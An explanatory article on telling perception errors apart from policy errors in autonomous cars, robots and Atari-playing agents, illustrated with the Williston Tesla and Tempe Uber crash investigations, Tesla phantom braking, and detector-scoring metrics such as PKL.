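# Perception errors in embodied and game-playing agents: documented cases, diagnosis and safety

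## Perception errors and policy errors: definitions and a test

Driverless cars, household robots and programs that play video games must estimate their surroundings from a camera, a laser scanner or the picture on a screen, and then choose an action. A perception error is a wrong action that would have been right had the agent's estimate been correct. A policy error is a wrong action that the agent would still take if its estimate were correct. The distinction matters to anyone repairing the agent, because a sharper camera won't stop a car from passing too close to a cyclist it already detects.

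A car on an empty motorway brakes hard because its software has mistaken the shadow of a bridge for a stopped vehicle. This is a phantom detection, in which an agent registers an object that is not there. Braking would have been the right response to a real stopped vehicle, so the car made a perception error. Another car drives at full speed past a parked van with a child standing behind it. The child is completely hidden from the camera by the van, an example of occlusion, in which one object hides another. This car registered everything it could but made a policy error, because a careful driver slows down next to a van that could be hiding someone. Researchers found similar difficulties with both imagined and hidden objects when they analysed an agent for the platform game CoinRun in 2020.

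### From the true state to the action

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, diagram the chain of events in Atari games, old console games that researchers use as a test bed. The game keeps a true state in memory, including where the ball and paddle are and which bricks remain. A drawing routine turns that state into a frame of pixels. This frame is the observation, which is what the agent receives at one moment. A neural network takes the frame and scores every possible action, and the scores determine which action the agent takes. The policy is the rule that maps observations to an action. The network may contain an internal estimate of the true state, such as the ball's position and direction, but nothing requires it to form one.

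Many driverless cars are designed to produce a list of objects before choosing an action. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual four parts of such a modular system. Perception turns sensor data into boxes around objects, prediction extends each box into a future path, planning chooses a path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake. Engineers can log whatever passes from one part to the next. In an end-to-end agent, a single trained network goes from sensor data to action without having to produce a list of objects, so engineers have nothing comparable to log.

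An inaccurate estimate often does no harm. Wang and colleagues took 100 simulated drives that had gone normally and randomly shifted, enlarged or shrank the boxes that the perception system passed on. About 3% of the drives failed with distortions of up to 10%, and 19% failed with distortions of up to 50%. A half-metre error in a box's position matters much more at a crossing than on the far side of a field. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore grades a detection error by how far it shifts the choice of a planner that maximises expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). A detector's accuracy score cannot establish whether a particular crash was perceptual, because that depends on what the rest of the system would have done with a better estimate.

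### Partial observability and belief

A situation is partially observable when an observation is not enough to determine the true state. Chess players see the whole position, but poker players have to play well without seeing all the cards. Driving is also partially observable, because a camera image of a van can look the same whether or not a child is behind it.

In such a world, an agent needs a belief, which is a probability for each state that could be the true one, rather than a single best guess. "Nobody is behind the van" is the best guess beside nearly every van, but a car that always acts on it will eventually hit someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in every 1,000 parked vans on a street have a child behind them, so the car's belief that a child is behind any one van is 0.2%. Suppose also that a ball rolls out from behind 1 of the 2 vans with a child and 1 of the 998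 without. Half the vans with a ball then have a child behind them, so seeing a ball raises the belief from 0.2% to 50%, even though the car still can't see behind the van.

Memory affects the agent's belief in the same way. A pedestrian who walked behind the van three seconds ago is probably still there, even though the current frame doesn't show them. A good policy therefore acts on everything the agent has observed so far.

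### Four faults

A phantom detection adds something to the agent's estimate that is not in the world. In a missed detection, the agent fails to register an object that is present in its observation. In a wrong classification, the agent registers an object but misidentifies it, as when an Uber test car's software kept changing its label for a woman before the car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. *EMPERROR* (2024), which generates plausible detector errors to stress-test driving planners, also includes bounding boxes with the wrong position or size.

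How common each fault is depends on the system, but invented objects can be much rarer than the other faults. *Dive into the Scene* (2026) checked what two vision-language models (models that take images and text and produce text) reported in a navigation environment. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, missed a present object in 23.8% of samples and invented one in 4.6%. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed one in 46.6% and invented one in 2.3%. Both models gave an object a wrong attribute far more often than they invented an object.

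The remaining fault, occlusion, is different because the information never reaches the agent. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) lists occlusion with misdetection and misclassification as things a driving policy should allow for. That is sound advice for a designer, but grouping them obscures whether perception or policy is at fault. A better detector cannot find a child whom the van hides completely, so only the policy can help, by slowing down where something could be hidden or by remembering what was visible earlier.

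Remembering an earlier detection can make a robot arm more tolerant of perception errors. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) studied a policy that receives a box around the object it should pick up, and deleted 60% of the boxes during the run. A version that depended on a fresh box in every frame fell from a score of 89.4% to 25.7%. Under the heaviest random jitter of the boxes, the policy scored 84.4% when anchored to the box from the first frame and 38.6% without the anchor.

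Treating "not visible" as "not there" is a mistake in its own right, and it can greatly increase a program's error rate. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) demonstrates this on a program that identifies birds from features such as wing colour. The experimenters picked photographs in which the program had every feature right, then set the features of body parts hidden from view to zero, as if the bird lacked them. The error rate rose to more than seven times its former level.

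### When braking for nobody is right

A good policy that slows down for what might be there will often slow down for nothing. To illustrate how often, suppose we assign invented penalties of 1 for needless braking, because of the jolt and delay, and 1,000 for hitting a person. If p is the probability that someone is in the way, driving on has an expected penalty of 1,000 × p. Braking has an expected penalty of 1 × (1 − p), since it is needless only when the road is clear. Braking therefore has the lower expected penalty when p exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 1 in 1,000.

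Over 10,000 moments at which p is 1 in 200, a car that brakes every time will stop for 50 people and 9,950 phantoms, for a total loss of 9,950. A car that never brakes will hit those 50 people, for a total loss of 50,000. Braking is therefore the right decision every time, even though 99.5% of the stops are for phantoms.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, makes the same argument about pain, vomiting and anxiety. When a protective response has only minor downsides, a missed danger is catastrophic and the evidence is uncertain, an optimal system gives many false alarms. Nesse adds that better information reduces false alarms without any loss of safety. For cars, this is a reason to improve the sensors rather than raise the threshold.

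This result depends on how much harm is assigned to each outcome. Hard braking on a motorway can cause a collision from behind, and if the harm of a needless stop is set at 50 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 1 in 21. The example still shows what "wrong" must mean in the definitions above. An action is wrong if it was a bad choice given the information the agent could have had, not merely because it turned out badly. One needless stop is therefore little evidence of an error. An investigator has to collect many cases in which the software put the probability of a person being there at 1 in 200, and count how often a person was there. If the actual rate is 1 in 20,000, the estimates are far too high and the stops are perception errors.

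### Ground-truth substitution

The definitions suggest an experiment. Give the agent a correct estimate and see whether it still goes wrong. In a simulator the procedure runs as follows:

1. Record a failed run, including what the agent had registered at each moment.
2. Compare the record with the true state and find the moments at which they differ.
3. At one such moment, put the true state in place of the agent's estimate, leave everything else alone and let the run continue.
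4. If the action becomes correct, the error was perceptual. If it stays wrong, it was a policy error.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, automated a version of this for agents that follow spoken-style directions through a building. They compare the agent's perception, memory, planning and decision separately with an expert's output, substitute the expert's output where the two differ, and continue the run from there. An error counts as a cause if correcting it turns failure into success, and if several errors qualify, they attribute the failure to the earliest. For three agents, correcting perception repaired between 84% and 86% of the failures attributed to perception. This is evidence that the corrections are good, but it doesn't show how common perception errors are, because the search for failures is designed to cover all four abilities. The reference output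 for perception also comes from another image-recognition model, which can make mistakes.

Some failures can be prevented only by correcting both perception and policy. Suppose a car fails to detect a cyclist, and its planner would have passed too close even if the cyclist had been detected. Correcting only the detection or only the planner would not prevent the collision. The four steps would return "policy error", which is true but incomplete. To catch such cases, an investigator has to try each correction separately and then both together. Such failures seem to be common. Wang and colleagues ran two existing programs that search for simulated crashes, and 47 of the 98 collisions from one program and 190 of the 265 from the other could not be attributed to a single module, typically because several had gone wrong before the impact.

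The test should substitute only what a perfect observer could have inferred from the same sensors up to that moment. If the car beside the van were given the complete true state, including the child, it would brake, and the test would classify the failure as perceptual even though no detector could have prevented it. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) follows this rule when it feeds simulator data to a car's controller, passing on only the visible part of a partly hidden object. *How To Not Train Your Dragon* (2023), a study of robots that search a home for a named object, reveals the true map step by step because a robot with the whole map would know where the object was before looking.

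With those precautions, the method can show how much better perception would help. In *How To Not Train Your Dragon*, perfect knowledge of the robot's own position raised success from 57.6% to 69.3%, and adding perfect object labels raised it to 84.2%. Even with a true record of the objects encountered so far, the robot remained about 15 points short of an ideal searcher, and better perception of that kind would not close the gap. *NaviScale* (2026) found a smaller effect on a similar task, where success rose from 64.3% to 70.9%.

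In *PRISM*, Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-5.2 household chores in a simulated flat. It completed 74% of 45 tasks with true lists of visible objects, 62% with lists from a vision-language model, and 64% with true lists from which 40% of the objects had been removed at random. Lim and colleagues conclude that real perception errors are systematic and fall on the objects that matter most, such as the refrigerator when the task is to fill a container. This is plausible, and the planner used nearly twice as much text with the vision-language model's lists, but the gap between 62% and 64% is only one task. The study gives firmer evidence that some failures are not perception errors, since about a quarter of the tasks failed even with true lists.

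### Where the test can mislead

Substitution may not work on an end-to-end agent, because the agent may have no separate estimate to replace or may hold one in a form that nobody can edit. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes this problem for networks that grade knee X-rays. Researchers can train a probe, a small extra model that reads a feature such as the width of the joint space from a network's internal activity. Even if the probe reads the feature fairly well, it does not show how to change that feature without changing others, so researchers cannot check whether the feature affects the grade. The paper's solution is to build the network with an explicit layer of named features, which in effect makes it modular.

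Asking an agent what it sees does not reliably show whether an error came from perception or policy. In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models name the obstacle in a scene and steer past it. Idefics3 named the wrong obstacle but steered successfully in 40.4% of runs, while a small Qwen model named the obstacle correctly but failed to steer past it in 23.3%. Hu and colleagues rightly warn against treating the four combinations of correct or incorrect naming and steering as causes, because the description a model gives may not be the estimate that guides its steering.

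Another problem is that a policy trained on faulty detections adapts to them and may perform worse with correct ones. *Perception Imitation* (2023) found that a driving planner trained on a detector's output outperformed one trained on perfect annotations when both drove with that detector. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, one network was trained to predict named features and a final grade together, with little weight on getting the features right. Replacing its feature values with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate, because the values it had learned no longer matched what the features' names meant.

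Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, works out the mechanism for simulated robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. The demonstrators steered towards the object, so the position of the arm is a clue to where the object is. A policy that trains on noisy readings of the object's position learns to rely on this clue. The weight it gives to the reading is α = V / (V + s²), where s is the typical size of the noise and V is the squared error of a guess based on the arm's position alone. For one type of policy, this guess was off by about 7 mm. With 12 mm of noise in training, α comes to 49 / (49 + 144), or about a quarter.

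When that policy gets a perfect reading, at any one moment it moves only a quarter of the way from its own guess towards the truth. The action may well stay wrong, and the test will then classify the failure as a policy error even though the root cause was poor perception during training. Over a whole run, the policies followed the reading more closely than α suggests, so correcting the reading at one moment can give a different result from correcting it throughout an episode. Even so, on a task of picking up a can, success with perfect readings fell from 100% for a policy trained without noise to 22% for policies trained with 24 mm of noise.

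It is less clear whether such a policy does worse with perfect readings than with the noisy ones it was trained on. At one noise level, Malili measured 37.5% success with perfect readings and 45% with noisy ones, a gap that chance could produce. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) added missed detections and position noise to agents playing two Atari games. Scores fell in Seaquest but rose in Kangaroo, which surprised the researchers. In *NaviScale*, a policy trained on predicted labels and given true labels at test time succeeded in 70.7% of searches, almost the same as the 70.9% for one trained on true labels. A sensible precaution is to run the same substitution on a second policy trained on correct estimates.

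### Attribution and controlled perturbation

When substitution is impossible, two weaker tools remain. One is attribution, which traces parts of a network's output to parts of its input or to its internal features. Its best-known product is the saliency map, a heat map that marks the image regions to which the output is most sensitive. A hot spot on an empty patch of road is a reason to suspect a phantom, but the map shows only that the output depends on that region, not what, if anything, the network detected there.

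In a controlled perturbation, a tester changes one feature of the input or the environment, such as by adding a pedestrian, removing a shadow or moving a van, then holds the rest fixed and measures the effect on the agent's action. Atrey and colleagues point out that most saliency methods also alter the image, but they blur or mask pixels in ways that no real game state would produce. Changing the game state and letting the game redraw the screen produces images of the kind the network was trained on, and the test then measures the effect of objects instead of pixels.

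### How perception errors bear on safety

In the simplest case, a perception error causes harm directly. A car fails to detect a person and hits them, or it brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the lorry behind hits it.

Perception errors also lead people to misjudge what an agent is trying to do. A game agent that walks past a coin may be pursuing another goal, which calls for a different training objective, or it may not have detected the coin, which calls for better vision. The behavior looks the same in both cases. Observers can also credit an agent with a purpose it lacks. A popular account of agents that play the brick-breaking game Breakout is that they learn to aim the ball at tunnels through the wall. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, including the tunnel, the saliency around the tunnel did not carry over as that account predicts.

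Attackers can exploit perception errors without altering the policy. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) looks for detection errors that will make a car's planner fail. In the formal state-adversarial model, an opponent changes what the agent observes but not the world itself.

Finally, a safeguard may rely on the same faulty detection as the agent it guards. Wang and colleagues score a planner by checking whether its path runs into any object that the earlier modules reported. This score is right for finding the module at fault, because it does not penalize the planner for objects that were never reported to it. It would be useless as a safety check against missed detections on the road, because a path straight through an undetected pedestrian would get a perfect score.

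*HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a less clear-cut example. Vision-language models steered a simulated human body through houses to find an object and, in some episodes, sit on it. Each movement was first checked for problems such as walking into an obstacle. The best model still collided with something in 39.5% of its steps and completed the full task in 16.8% of episodes. It recognised its targets well enough once they were in view, but misjudged where its own body was and whether it had arrived. Li and colleagues do not count that as a failure of perception. Under the definitions used here, however, the body's position is part of the true state, so a wrong estimate of it can cause a perception error. A check that depends on the same estimate will tend to miss the same collisions.

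## Missed and phantom obstacles in the first automated cars, 2016 to 2022

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The driver was using Autopilot, which steered to keep the car in its lane and adjusted its speed to keep its distance from vehicles ahead. The car struck the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath it. The impact tore off the roof and killed the driver. The car also had a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but neither responded.

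The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied the car's stored data. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), nothing in the data indicated that the car had registered the truck as either a moving vehicle or a stationary object. The cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead for the last 95 seconds before the crash. The two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react.

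This was a missed detection, but also a known limit of the design. Tesla intended the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined the system for defects. According to its report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the camera's processor recognised vehicles using a large collection of images of their rear ends. The side of a trailer did not count as a target, and the radar looked for objects moving in the same direction as the car. With the cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object it couldn't classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it.

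NHTSA found no defect, largely because other carmakers' systems had the same limitation. On a test track, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing or turning across its path. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none reported designing emergency braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016.

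If the car's estimate had included a trailer across its lane, Tesla's rules would probably have made it brake, so the failure looks like a perception error. But that diagnosis depends on how much of the estimate is corrected. If only the camera's detection were corrected, the rule that both sensors must agree could still have prevented braking. Investigators could not replay what the camera saw, because the images on the car's memory card came from an unrelated event.

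Besides better detection, possible remedies included limiting where the steering aid worked and how long drivers could disengage. Tesla's manual restricted the aid to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let the driver use it on a road with cross traffic. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Tesla's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

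### Tempe, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until it hit her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence, in which every label after the first comes from the lidar, a laser scanner on the roof.

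| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
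| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally received the goal of continuing along that lane. An unknown object received no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

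The changing labels were therefore more harmful than an ordinary misclassification. At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers more than the width of a lane in three seconds, so her positions over that time would have shown that she was crossing the road. Without them, the software alternated between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would travel along the lane beside the car.

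Uber defined an emergency as a situation where preventing a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. (This rate of change is called jerk.) When the software recognised an emergency, it held back its braking for one second, or until the operator took control, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

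If the hazard remained after the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, provided it calculated that this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to apply maximum braking just to make a crash less severe. A real emergency that needs harder braking than the software allowed will usually still need it a second later, so the rules left most such cases to the person in the driver's seat.

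### Substituting the truth at each step

The result of ground-truth substitution depends on when in this sequence it is applied. Suppose an investigator corrects the predicted path 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away. The software normally changed its plan when another road user's predicted path crossed the car's own. At 45 mph and within Uber's limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It travelled that far in a little over two seconds, so a correct prediction any earlier than that before impact would have let it stop without entering an emergency.

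The failure to slow down during those early seconds was therefore a perception error. The sensors had located the woman, but the system wrongly predicted where she was heading. The immediate cause was a rule that Uber's engineers had written for handling past positions, and a more sensitive lidar would not have changed that rule.

Correcting only the label might not have been enough. If the label had changed to "pedestrian" for just a moment, the software would have treated this as another new classification and ignored her history again. If the label had persisted, the software might have predicted a crossing from her speed and direction. But the software did not assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and the NTSB concluded that its design made no allowance for jaywalking.

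Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the company's results, which appear in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the newer version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber had changed several parts of the software at once, so the rerun doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history helped, but it does show that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash.

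By 1.5 seconds before impact, even a correct prediction would have come too late for the car to stop within its limits. At 1.2 seconds, the system's estimate was good enough to act on, since it placed an object labelled as a bicycle in the car's lane and showed that a collision was imminent. Labelling the object as a pedestrian would not have changed the response, so holding back the brakes at that point was a policy error.

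Several rules contributed to that error, and removing only one would have made little difference. Without the one-second delay, the alarm would have sounded earlier, but the software would still have chosen to slow down gradually. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed braking to lessen a crash, the car would have had only 0.2 seconds to brake. Even with both rules changed, the limit on jerk would have kept the brakes from reaching the permitted maximum before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the impact in that case at 30 to 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which by the same calculation would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

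The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking had a different policy, but it was inactive while Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated its own system with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB reports that the system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations it avoided the collision by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

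Uber's software recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds after Volvo's system would have begun to brake, according to a simulation. The simulation favoured Volvo by assuming perfect sensors, but it suggests that a better braking policy could have saved her even after several seconds of poor prediction.

### Probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last long glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

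It listed as contributing factors that Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively and lacked measures against complacency, and it traced all three to a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk and that Arizona did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

This finding is compatible with calling the car's early failure a perception error and its late failure a policy error, because a probable cause covers the whole operation, including the people who were supposed to catch the software's mistakes. The finding also affects how to judge the braking rules, since holding back the brakes for a second is easier to defend if an alert person is ready to use them. Uber's rules depended on that person, but the company had little assurance that she was watching, and its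 software did not alert her when the delay began.

Before resuming tests on public roads in December 2018, Uber removed the delay, allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. According to the NTSB, Uber told investigators that the changes had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. That is encouraging, but the new tests took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

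### Phantom braking

Uber had reason to fear unnecessary braking, which hundreds of Tesla owners later reported. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) records 354 complaints over nine months, in an estimated population of 416,000 vehicles. Drivers said their cars had braked suddenly at highway speeds, often repeatedly on the same trip. When NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data on 4 May, it put the total at 758.

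After more than four years, NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which covers 695,000 vehicles. NHTSA had received 1,182 reports directly and 25,731 from Tesla, or about 25,900 in total after it removed duplicates. A typical complaint described a loss of 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions or injuries.

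NHTSA closed the case without requiring Tesla to act, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the unexpected braking. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. These figures are a poor measure of how often the cars braked for no reason, because NHTSA found that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage.

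Complaints can't establish that a particular stop was a perception error either, because a driver who saw an empty lane can't know what the software had registered there. Many incidents happened in sunshine on roads with shadows, which suggests phantom detections. But a car might instead have correctly detected a vehicle in the next lane and wrongly predicted that it would pull in. Distinguishing these possibilities requires the car's internal records, or a rerun with the false object removed.

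NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing radar could plausibly increase phantom braking, because the car can no longer use it to catch a mistaken camera detection. The timing doesn't prove this, and the updates in 2022 suggest that software also played a part.

### Why fewer false alarms can mean more misses

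A detector has to act on uncertain evidence, because a shadow can resemble a stopped vehicle and a pale trailer can resemble the sky. If engineers raise the threshold of evidence for braking, the car will ignore more shadows but also more trailers. With the same sensors and software, a higher threshold can reduce false alarms, but it cannot reduce misses and may increase them.

Requiring two sensors to agree has a similar effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera and a radar each detect 95% of real obstacles, and that each reports a phantom on 1 in every 1,000 clear stretches of road. If their errors are independent, the choice of rule gives these results:

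| The car brakes when | Real obstacles missed | Clear stretches with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.25% | About 2 in 1,000 |
| The camera reports an obstacle | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 9.75% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Requiring agreement almost eliminates false alarms here, but it nearly doubles the misses compared with using the camera alone. Real sensors do not fail independently. The trailer at Williston was an unusual target for both the camera and the radar, so a second sensor offered less protection there than it does in the table.

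Waiting for more evidence also leaves less room to stop when the obstacle is real. Uber's car was travelling at about 43 mph when it recognised the emergency, and during the one-second delay it covered nearly 19 metres, most of the remaining distance to the bicycle. The delay might have prevented a needless hard stop if the bicycle had been a phantom.

Carmakers knew about this trade-off before either crash. NHTSA quotes a 2011 report from an industry project that tested automatic braking systems on crossing vehicles and found that none responded reliably. According to the report, the feature was not expected soon, partly because braking in these crashes was difficult to balance against more false activations. NHTSA also notes that Tesla and Mercedes designed their object classifiers to avoid braking for false positives.

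Driver feedback may push manufacturers in the same direction. Drivers notice every needless stop, but they may not notice that a car fails to detect crossing trucks until one crosses. Complaints are therefore a much better measure of phantom detections than of missed ones. A company that tuned its cars to reduce complaints could make them more dangerous without any warning.

The harm a mistake does also depends on where the object is. A phantom obstacle directly ahead may cause hard braking, while one far to the side is harmless at almost any threshold.

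### Scoring detections by their effect on the plan

Standard accuracy scores for detectors mostly don't reflect this difference. Mean average precision (mAP), a common score based on how many detections are correct and how many objects the detector finds, counts a phantom directly in front of the car about the same as one 30 metres behind it. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) proposes measuring how much a detector's errors change the path a planner would choose.

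Their method is close to ground-truth substitution. A planner receives the true objects in a scene and produces a probability for each place the car could be at each future moment. It then does the same with the detected objects. The score, planning KL-divergence or PKL, adds up the differences between the two predictions:

PKL = Σ D( p(x at time t + Δ | true objects) ‖ p(x at time t + Δ | detected objects) )

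Here x is the car's position, t is the present, and the sum is over future moments Δ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For probabilities P and Q, it is the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)) over all positions x. A perfect detector scores zero, and higher scores are worse.

In a simplified case, the planner considers one future moment and two possible positions, "further along the road" and "stopped here". Given the true objects, it assigns these positions probabilities of 90% and 10%. A phantom directly ahead changes the probabilities to 20% and 80%, so the score is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8), or about 1.15. A phantom in a car park beside the road changes them only to 88% and 12%. The score is then about 0.002, less than 1/500 of the first, although each case involves a single false detection.

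Philion and colleagues trained their planner on more than 1.2 million recorded trajectories from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The planner used a map and the objects from the previous two seconds to predict the car's position over roughly the next four. When they deleted vehicles from the list of objects, PKL penalised the loss of near and fast ones more heavily. The nuScenes Detection Score, a standard measure that combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and size, barely distinguished these vehicles from the others. The detection that PKL ranked worst was a phantom just ahead of the car, which made a truck in front appear to be moving backwards.

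The researchers also chose 75 scenes on which PKL and the nuScenes score disagreed, and asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Across 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with the nuScenes score 21% of the time. Because of how the scenes were chosen, the 79% is not a general rate of agreement between PKL and human judgement. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

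PKL's dependence on its planner is a more basic difficulty. If the planner gives little weight to pedestrians at the roadside, failing to detect them will barely affect the score. Philion and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that phantom pedestrians on a pavement don't matter when a car is waiting at a light but could mislead a driverless taxi looking for its passenger. They offer PKL as an alternative to standard scores, not as the only score to use.

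### Objections and later measures

The size of a change in a car's path also doesn't show how much harm it causes. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* illustrates this with traffic cones. One car makes a large detour around a phantom cone, which does little harm. Another misjudges a real cone's position, moves slightly to the right and hits it. PKL can give the detour a worse score than the collision, although the collision does more harm.

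The paper instead separates the part of an error that affects the choice between two actions from the part that doesn't. In its worked example, a car two metres wide drives down the middle of a road six metres wide. A cone stands between two and three metres to one side of the centre line, out of the car's path, but the detector places it within a metre of the centre line on the same side. Hitting the cone carries a penalty of 10, and stopping hard carries a penalty of 5. Given the cone's true position, driving on has no penalty and is better than stopping by 5. Given the detected position, driving on has a penalty of 10, so stopping is better by 5 and the car stops unnecessarily.

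By the paper's measure, only a third of the error affects this decision. The rest concerns details such as exactly where the cone stands within the car's path. The method can also detect a phantom obstacle that brings the planner's options closer in score, even if its choice stays the same. A comparison of final paths would miss this. But the method needs a planner that explicitly scores outcomes, and its results depend on those scores.

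*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that measures based on mAP predicted driving performance considerably better than a planner-centred measure did. The study connected detectors to a planner and compared the detectors' scores with how well the resulting cars drove. The planner-centred measure, based on the average distance between planned paths, had correlations of 0.78 with the overall driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. The nuScenes score predicted driving better than mAP alone.

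This result is a good reason to keep the standard scores. It may be because a detector with fewer errors overall usually has fewer dangerous ones too, so a simple count can rank whole detectors well. But a count would be a poor way to decide which of two individual errors to fix first. The study used only one planner and a fairly simple driving score, and its measure of path distance was not PKL.

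Newer scores try to measure danger more directly. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that matter to the car's plan, and compares the corners of their boxes instead of the centres. Because it leaves out hidden objects, the score does not measure whether the car slows down where someone could be hidden. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because an error in one can affect how dangerous an error in the other is. On a dataset of simulated accidents, it identified safety-critical errors that conventional scores had missed.

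*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how much effort a car would need to avoid a collision after each perception error, without running a full planner. Uber's software used a similar quantity, the braking needed to prevent a crash, to define an emergency. With such a measure, the wrong path prediction in Tempe would be rated more serious as the car approached, even while the label stayed the same. The measure requires a list of detected objects, which an end-to-end agent does not provide.

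## Saliency maps of Atari agents and the experiments that tested them, from 2017

An Atari agent that shoots the wrong thing leaves no log of labels and predicted paths like the one investigators used to reconstruct the Tempe crash. Researchers turned to saliency maps instead, and by 2019 they had used them to explain dozens of episodes of good and bad play. At least one explanation was that the agent had mistaken one object for another.

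### How to make a saliency map

Early saliency maps used gradients. In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Baram and Mannor calculated how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the network's estimate of future reward. Such maps are quick to compute but can be hard to read. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) reports very noisy maps for an agent playing Seaquest, a submarine game.

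In 2018, Iyer and colleagues introduced object saliency, which works on whole objects. A program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over it in the background colour and measures how much the network's action values change.

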